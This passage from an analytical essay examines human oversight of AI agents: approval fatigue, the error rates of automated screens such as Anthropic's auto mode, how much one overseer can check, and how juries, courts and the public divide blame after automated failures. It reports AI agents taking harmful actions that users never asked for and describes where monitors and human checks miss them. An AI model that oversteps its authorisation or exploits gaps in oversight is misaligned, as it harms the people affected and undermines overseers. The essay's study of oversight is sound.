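Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are harder to question. This is plausible, but they do not claim to have measured it.

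They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. Experience does seem to change how people supervise agents, as later evidence shows, but it will not enable them to react in a fifth of a second.

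The overseer doesn't control most of these processes. The employer decides whether staff practise without the agent, and the designer decides how many prompts appear and how long the agent runs between them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable it is. If so, developers have some responsibility for choosing a level that a person can supervise.

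### What people catch when they check agents

Anthropic published the largest recent measurement in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated screen, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

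Anthropic was arguing that its customers should switch to auto mode, and the study's design probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a dangerous command in a test environment may not seem very dangerous. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain some of the decline. Even if real developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

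Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

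Smaller studies show how people miss things. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with an agent that browses the web. Leaving aside runs that hit technical trouble or ran out of time, person and agent together got the task wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in an online basket;
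- five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers;
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

They then built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The sample was small, but the result gives reason to doubt that clearer logs will solve the problem. An overseer who confidently approves a mistake will look careless afterwards, even if the display caused that confidence.

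For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Besides approving prompts, the developers set limits before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were mostly experienced programmers in well-resourced organisations, and the researchers expect other users to find oversight harder.

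In some jobs the overseer is also less accurate than the agent. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compared people and agents on simulated office workdays. People passed 69 per cent of the technical checks, even with an AI assistant on most days, and the agents averaged 95 per cent. On checks that required discretion and fairness, they scored about the same, at 56 and 57 per cent. Eighteen people caught the assistant making a mistake, and only two said they would trust an AI to do such a day's work unchecked. So people are willing to check, but someone who makes more technical errors than the agent is unlikely to find its errors by redoing the work.

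### How many actions can one person check?

Even a tireless and skilled overseer runs out of time to check an agent's actions. Suppose the hospital's agent takes 600 actions an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds. One nurse working without a pause can check 120 actions an hour, or 20 per cent of the total. If the nurse picks actions at random and spots 80 per cent of the harmful ones among those checked, the nurse catches 0.20 × 0.80 = 16 per cent of all harmful actions.

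Of every 100 harmful actions, 84 get through. The nurse never opened 80 of those and misjudged the other 4 after checking them. Anyone who blamed the nurse for misjudging a harmful action that got through would therefore be wrong about 19 times in 20.

Checking the riskiest actions first greatly increases the share of harmful actions that the nurse catches. That share is then the fraction of harmful actions that the ranking puts in front of the nurse, multiplied by the fraction of those that the nurse spots. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real error rates for a screen that combines a quick filter, which errs on the side of blocking, with a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The quick filter flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With the slower check added, the screen flagged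 only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of the overstepping ones.

In Anthropic's product the screen blocks actions itself. Suppose the hospital instead sent whatever a similar screen flagged to the nurse:

| What the nurse checks | Checks per hour | Harmful actions that reach the nurse | Caught if the nurse spots 80% | Caught if the nurse spots 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
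| A random sample | 120 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| Whatever the quick filter flags | about 51 | 93% | 75% | 13% |
| Whatever the full screen flags | 2 or 3 | 83% | 66% | 11% |

The last column uses the detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers. Even with an excellent ranking, a nurse that inattentive achieves less than a careful nurse does with random checks.

The improvement also depends on the screen recognising the harm, and 52 cases from one company's coding work are little evidence that it would do so for drug orders. Flagged actions have to wait for an answer, because at 600 an hour the agent takes five more actions during a single check. The nurse has to stay attentive between alerts, which may be hard with only two or three an hour. The harm also has to be visible in a single action. A screen that judged each refusal separately would not have flagged the agent that turned the students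 away.

Choosing where to look is also hard. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, rather than people, on financial summaries that contained planted errors. When the reviewer could look up only one line, it picked the faulty one 32 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random choice.

Ranking also changes who appears to be at fault. With the quick filter and a nurse who spots 80 per cent of the harmful actions sent for review, about 25 of every 100 harmful actions get through, and the nurse has approved nearly three-quarters of those. The nurse now has far more control, so it is fair for the nurse to take more of the blame. But the log will show the nurse's approval beside most of the failures, and it will show the 75 harmful actions the nurse stopped only if someone designs it to.

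The volume of work to review is growing much faster than anyone's reading speed. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock market filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Each engineer's daily output of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An engineer who needed ten minutes to read a day's code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours at the same pace. Reading every line would leave no time for other work, so engineers have to rely on tests, automated screens and samples.

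### From a stop button to a real exchange

The phrase "human in the loop" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of control. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish them using the theory of computation. They treat the automated system as a machine that can pause and consult a human, who acts as an "oracle", an outside source that answers its questions. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The human can also stop the machine, but this does not count because it produces no output.

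- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real queries. The machine's output does not depend on *f*, and the human can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one real query, at the end. The machine does its own work *h* on the input *x*, and the human's answer becomes the output, *f*(*h*(*x*)). Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction** involves more than one real query, with no fixed limit, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

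They illustrate this with a route planner, which might propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the start. By the same reasoning, a nurse who can only approve or halt each order is doing trivial monitoring, however many orders the nurse reviews. If the agent offered three possible doses, the nurse's choice would be an endpoint action.

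Chiodo and colleagues think trivial monitoring is unlikely to count as "effective" oversight under the AI Act. They favour involved interaction because the person learns something about what the machine is doing from each real query. But they see an unavoidable trade-off between understanding a decision and assigning blame for it. When a person only presses "approve", their contribution is easy to identify. After forty questions and answers, it is much easier to see how the decision came about, but much harder to say whose contribution caused the harm.

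The trade-off concerns who influenced the result, which is different from who deserves blame. The nurse is convenient to blame partly because it is easy to establish that the nurse pressed "approve". The mathematics cannot settle what is fair, but it supports the view that someone who could only stop the agent should answer, at most, for failing to stop it, and never for how it chose the dose.

The model also treats the human as fixed, so *f* gives answers of the same quality however many queries the machine sends. But Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up, which suggests that answers get worse with repetition. Chiodo and colleagues do recognise that long interactions can tire people and that many small exchanges may hide how little the person is engaging. More queries therefore give an overseer more control only up to a point, and a designer would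 probably do better with a few that deserve thought.

### Where oversight works

People seem to engage when an agent asks them about something large enough to think about. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, but users evidently read the plans, and they do so before the agent acts.

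Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. As users gained experience, they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, particularly when something seemed unusual. That looks more like good supervision than fatigue, although the figures do not measure how often the interruptions prevented harm.

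The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who confirmed only at the end had to search the whole history to find where an agent had gone wrong, while those who wanted to catch errors as they happened had to watch constantly. It recommends scheduling checks according to how long they take and how accurate the agent is. Automated screening can free up time for these checks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that only about 7 per cent of chats using its screening interrupt the user.

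People are most useful where they have knowledge the agent lacks. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Those shares are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves, through code and logs. The human often found the errors that took scientific judgment to spot, such as results that made no physical sense. Similarly, a nurse who knows the patient could catch errors made by an agent that has only the patient's record.

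Such gains are not automatic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making people record their own view before they see the agent's, which should reduce over-reliance. However, they note that users may dislike such systems. A company that wants fast approvals and happy staff therefore has little reason to build one.

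Anthropic still advises its customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to understand them. Under those conditions, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it can fairly take much of the blame. If a company labels every change high-stakes and sends them all to one engineer, that engineer is back to checking one action in five.

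## Whom do people blame when a supervised system fails?

An engineer who can check only one action in five deserves little blame for the other four, but the public may still blame the engineer for them. Elish's evidence for moral crumple zones came from a handful of accidents. Researchers can test the idea more directly by describing the same failure to different people, changing a detail and comparing whom they blame. The results partly support her. When a person and a machine make the same mistake, people blame the person more, though only slightly in the most representative sample. They also tend to blame a person less if they know the person had little control.

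These experiments measure how much overseers blame themselves, how much onlookers blame them, and whether mock jurors would hold them liable. The three judgments can differ, so an overseer who feels no guilt may still lose a lawsuit.

### Drivers and automated cars

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale,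 and when the driver was a machine, they rated either the car or its manufacturer.

When only the second driver erred, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both erred, participants blamed the human more in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Same scenarios, new participants | 382 | 17.5 |
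| 3. Dilemmas in which someone would die either way | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Crash presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Study 5 deserves the most weight because its participants resembled the American public. Allowing for sampling error, the gap in that study was between about 1 and 4 points. It ran in the same direction in most demographic groups, but a gap that small would rarely change who takes the blame for an accident.

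*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports the average ratings. A human supervising a machine driver got 73 points of blame, and a human supervising another human got 74, so working with a machine did not increase the supervisor's blame. The gap in the first study arose because people blamed the machine less. As main driver, it got 57 points with a human supervisor and 68 with a second machine.

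This is stronger evidence for Elish's claim that the human shields the machine from blame than for the rest of her idea. Her metaphor suggests that the machine's blame passes to the human, but in this experiment some of it disappeared. A company could still benefit, because a human supervisor seems to reduce the blame that falls on its product.

The second driver always had the last chance to act, but this made little difference to the ratings. In four of the five studies, the second driver's rating was within two points of the main driver's, and in the other it was about seven points lower. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they did not excuse the machine for being less capable. Awad and Levine leave the cause open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

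Participants gave some blame even to people with no control. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, its passenger got 33 points. But when a human driver made the same mistake in an ordinary car, the car or its maker got 36, so people may just give everyone involved some blame.

### When people know that control was limited

A newer experiment gives evidence against Elish. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a story about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. The participants rated the responsibility of a human reviewer and an AI system from 1 to 7. Each person read one of three versions:

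| What the AI and the reviewer did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI searched documents and the human judged the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI made a recommendation that the human could inspect and change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis and the human mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer in the last version is closest to a nurse who approves an agent's orders. Participants held that reviewer less responsible than the AI, but still rated the reviewer's responsibility near the middle of the scale. That may or may not be too high for someone who only checked procedure.

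The versions changed the AI's abilities and the human's authority and chances to step in all at once, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the AI seeming more autonomous and how much from the human having less control. The ratings also combine blame with related ideas, such as a duty to prevent errors. Participants could not rate the AI's developer or the institution that used it.

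The two sets of results are compatible. The supervisor in the car experiments had full power to steer, while Liu and Li told some participants that the reviewer had a minor role. People seem to blame a supervisor less when they know the supervisor's control was limited. After a real accident, they may not know this. Early press coverage of Three Mile Island gave little space to the control room's faults, and a hospital's log may record the nurse's approval but not that the nurse had three seconds to give it.

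### When the machine was right and the human was wrong

A machine's warning can increase the blame placed on the person who received it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice suits. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after treatment came too late.

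In the brain case, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. Nearly three-quarters did so when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* points out that the fall from 56 to 50 per cent was not statistically significant. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore counted against the radiologist, but there was no clear evidence that the radiologist was protected when the AI made the same mistake.

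Some of the extra blame is fair, because a correct warning gives a radiologist good reason to look again. Overruling one is therefore worse than missing a bleed unaided. How much worse depends on how often the warnings are wrong. If nine warnings in ten are false alarms, a radiologist who overrules one is usually right, but a juror who hears only about the case that went wrong can't know that.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if jurors were told how often its all-clear results were wrong. Jurors were also more lenient when told how often the AI's alarms were false, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI is always right and feel more sympathy for a radiologist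 who disagreed with it once they know that it isn't.

Blame also depends on how a hospital organises the work. In a follow-up study, first released as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's answer already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) found against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) for the one who read it twice. The gap is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

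This comes close to a moral crumple zone, because the radiologist may not choose the workflow. A hospital that saves time by having its radiologists read each scan once, after the AI, may be making them easier to sue. But participants could decide only whether the radiologist was liable, not whether the hospital that set up the workflow or the company that built the AI was. The study also does not establish whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

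### Safety in agreeing with the machine

People can see the same medical treatment as more reasonable when the doctor's decision agrees with an AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues found evidence of this among Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

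All participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. A doctor who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's agreement raised the score by about 0.4 points in each case, although the treatment and the harm were the same. Germans, including the doctors, also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice from the AI than to accept it.

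These differences are modest, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the American participants, who either didn't finish or failed attention checks. Still, the results suggest a problem for human oversight. The nurse is there to disagree with the hospital's agent when it is wrong, but a nurse who worries about being sued has some reason to go along with it.

### How overseers judge themselves

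Faas and colleagues tested how overseers judge themselves by having 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, such as a failed camera, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

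People who had only one available action felt much less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. By a standard conversion, the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in how people ranked their own responsibility. Their ratings of the developer did not change, so overseers who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that ratings of the AI did not change either, but their detailed results show a small difference between people with one option and people with six, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation.

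Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so people with several options seem to have felt responsible for something they could not control. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes in the first nine emergencies than people whose only option was always correct, and some may have been thinking of those earlier crashes when they answered. But the result suggests that self-blame depends on appearing to have a choice as well as on having one.

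Faas and colleagues recognise that this creates a temptation for designers. A company could give its overseers two buttons, neither of which would prevent the harm, and the overseers would probably still feel responsible. The experiment included a similarly ineffective choice. Participants could reject every option, which could not save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. If Elish is right that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights, such a design could also make overseers less likely to defend themselves.

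The participants were not professional overseers and the crashes had no consequences. Faas and colleagues also did not ask about the company using the drone, though they acknowledge that the company might share the responsibility.

### When the AI takes the blame

An AI can also draw blame away from people. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) applied Elish's metaphor to the AI instead of the person. They asked 113 students to message a partner by phone and agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Some pairs used WhatsApp, an ordinary messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which suggested replies written by AI.

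When the conversation failed, students using WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility on average. Those using Allo gave the partner 64 per cent, themselves 20 per cent and the AI the remaining 16 per cent. A few students accounted for much of the AI's share, which fell to 7.5 per cent when the most extreme answers were left out. The partner had never used an AI reply, so students were giving the AI some of the blame for messages it had not written. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost no credit.

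The evidence is thin, however. Each failed condition had only 24 conversations in the final analysis, and the two groups used different apps. More importantly, only the Allo group could assign the AI a share of the blame, and people may well assign some to an extra party just because it is listed.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers an explanation for the effect. In two studies, people told that a sender had used AI treated the message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. They judged senders of cold messages less harshly and gave senders of warm messages less credit. If the same applies to oversight, the nurse might receive less praise for catching a problem, and less blame for missing one, when an AI is involved.

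But people sometimes hold AI more responsible for success than for failure. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on an experiment in which 940 people judged drivers who had used a navigation aid. Participants insisted that the AI-powered aids were mere tools, yet held them partly responsible for the outcome, especially when it was good. They did not hold an ordinary instrument responsible.

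Blaming an AI may be a way of blaming its maker. In the car experiments, participants gave the car and the company similar ratings, and the drone overseers held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. But no participants had to divide the blame for an AI agent's mistake between the person supervising it, the employer and the developer, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about how people would judge the nurse, the hospital and the provider together.

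### From imaginary cases to real ones

Awad and Levine note that studies have found mixed evidence on whether responses to imaginary cases predict real behaviour. The large differences are mostly between what people say they would do and what they actually do, and judgments about other people may carry over better to real cases. They also see their findings reflected in press coverage of the first fatal crashes involving automated cars. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 with Autopilot on, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but a later investigation found no evidence for it. Two prominent crashes are weak evidence, though, and the emotional details and commentators' opinions in news coverage also change how people assign blame.

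Mock verdicts are further removed from real ones because real jurors hear rival experts, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other. How people learn about a case also matters. *Intimate partner rape*, a 2026 paper on verdicts in a very different kind of trial, cites research in which people blamed the victim less after watching a video than after reading a summary.

A moderate difference between individual jurors could also become a large one between juries. In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case. If each juror independently had a 75 per cent chance of siding with the patient, the figure for the radiologist who read the scan once, at least nine would do so on a first vote about 64 per cent of the time. At 53 per cent, the figure for the radiologist who read it twice, this would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Discussion among the jurors would change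 these results.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed since some of these experiments. Awad and Levine collected their first data in 2017, and Bernstein warns in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI, and of the humans who use it, are changing quickly. In the chemotherapy experiment, Americans gave much the same pattern of answers in 2023 as in 2020. This is some reassurance, but the AI in that story gave advice and a doctor made the decision.

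## How have courts divided blame between operators and companies?

Courts have so far rarely had to decide how much blame belongs to someone assigned to oversee an AI agent. Most of the decided cases concern vehicles, aircraft and professionals who signed off on work that a machine had produced. These older cases are useful because the people in them had much the same job as the nurse, which was to notice that an automated system was going wrong and correct it in time. But they had more direct control than many overseers of agents have, because they could use a brake pedal, a control stick or a legal database.

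Outcomes vary widely. After a fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. A French court convicted an airline and an aircraft maker, holding them entirely responsible for a crash that many newspapers had blamed on the pilots. A Florida jury put two-thirds of the fault for a Tesla crash on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Much of the variation depends on the kind of proceeding, because criminal courts, civil courts and professional bodies can act against different parties.

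### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. At about 40 miles an hour, the car was then roughly 100 metres from her and had plenty of room to stop. But Uber had not programmed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash sequence, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software never detected that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it was planning a path around her as if she were stationary.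 It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports.

Even then the car did not brake hard. It began to slow gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so Uber was relying on Vasquez to brake or steer in an emergency. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that this braking would have stopped the car in time.

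Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking away from the road for long periods, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to a television programme and was looking at work messages on another phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

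The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and by doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, still used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, which suggests that better software could have prevented her death whatever Vasquez was doing. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired as contributing factors.

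The criminal case did not divide blame this way. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, took over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, she found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

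Vasquez only partly meets the three-part test for a moral crumple zone. She had little control over the software but considerable control over the outcome, because she had a working brake, the authority to use it and a clear instruction to watch the road. The alert came too late to help, but her job was to look for hazards without waiting for one. Looking at a phone for long stretches was also closer to a choice than to drifting attention, even if some of the messages were about work.

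The other two conditions fit the criminal case better. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, removed the second person from the car and seldom checked on the one who remained, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Outside the criminal courts, the NTSB publicly criticised Uber, and the company paid Herzberg's relatives. Vasquez may well have deserved her conviction. If the outcome was unfair, it was because nobody at Uber had to defend the company's decisions before a judge.

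### Air France Flight 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 died in the crash, so they could not give their side in court. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without a reliable airspeed, so it switched off. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from making dangerous manoeuvres.

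One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his control stick, and the plane climbed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it.

Elish describes how the cockpit made the confusion worse. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The senior pilot returned to the cockpit but could not work out what was happening either. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228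 people on board died.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she objects to what the story left out. France's crash investigators, the BEA, blamed a combination of frozen sensors, confusing feedback, poor training and the crew's response. American news outlets concentrated on the crew. A CNN report explained only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring the systems than flying by hand.

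She also points out that regulators' certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the pilot takes the blame because the autopilot met its standard. An AI agent that hands an emergency to the nurse with the required notice could pass the same kind of test.

The courts took 17 years to reach a different view. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped. A conviction required proof that the companies had been negligent and that their negligence had caused the crash, and the second was not proven, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

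On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports the court's findings that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problem was and had failed to inform airlines' crews properly. The court also found that Air France had not trained its pilots for sensor icing or told them enough about it. The airline's lawyer had told the court that it had the means to provide high-altitude training but had "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

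The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter, which Insurance Journal equated to a few minutes' revenue. The two fines total about €2,000 for each person who died. The verdict still mattered to the families. Daniele Lamy, who leads a victims' association and lost her son, said that it had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, and Newsday (2026) reports that a French pilots' union was also satisfied. Nelson Faria Marinho, who leads a Brazilian association and also lost a son, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but as with the Therac-25, the blame fell on companies rather than on the people who had made their decisions.

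The convictions are not final. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families said the court might order another full trial. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also pointed out that earlier decisions had cleared it.

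The phrase "solely and entirely" is striking because the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. The court seems to have treated the pilots' errors as a result of the companies' failures, whereas the BEA's report had focused mainly on what the crew did. Both accounts can be true if pulling back on the stick caused the stall and pilots without the right training were likely to pull back.

The pilots are a better example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez. They had the controls and a few minutes to act, but they lacked clear information and suitable training, so they had much less effective control than it seemed. They also made their errors during an emergency, whereas Vasquez had stopped watching before hers began. For years the pilots took most of the public blame while the companies went unconvicted. If the ruling stands, it will have corrected this too late to help the crew. A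 living overseer in their position could easily have lost a career while waiting for it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the fault for a fatal crash between a driver who behaved very badly and Tesla, whose Autopilot system had allowed him to. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

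McGee was clearly at fault. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, sets out the evidence. He had pressed the accelerator to override Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up, and that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

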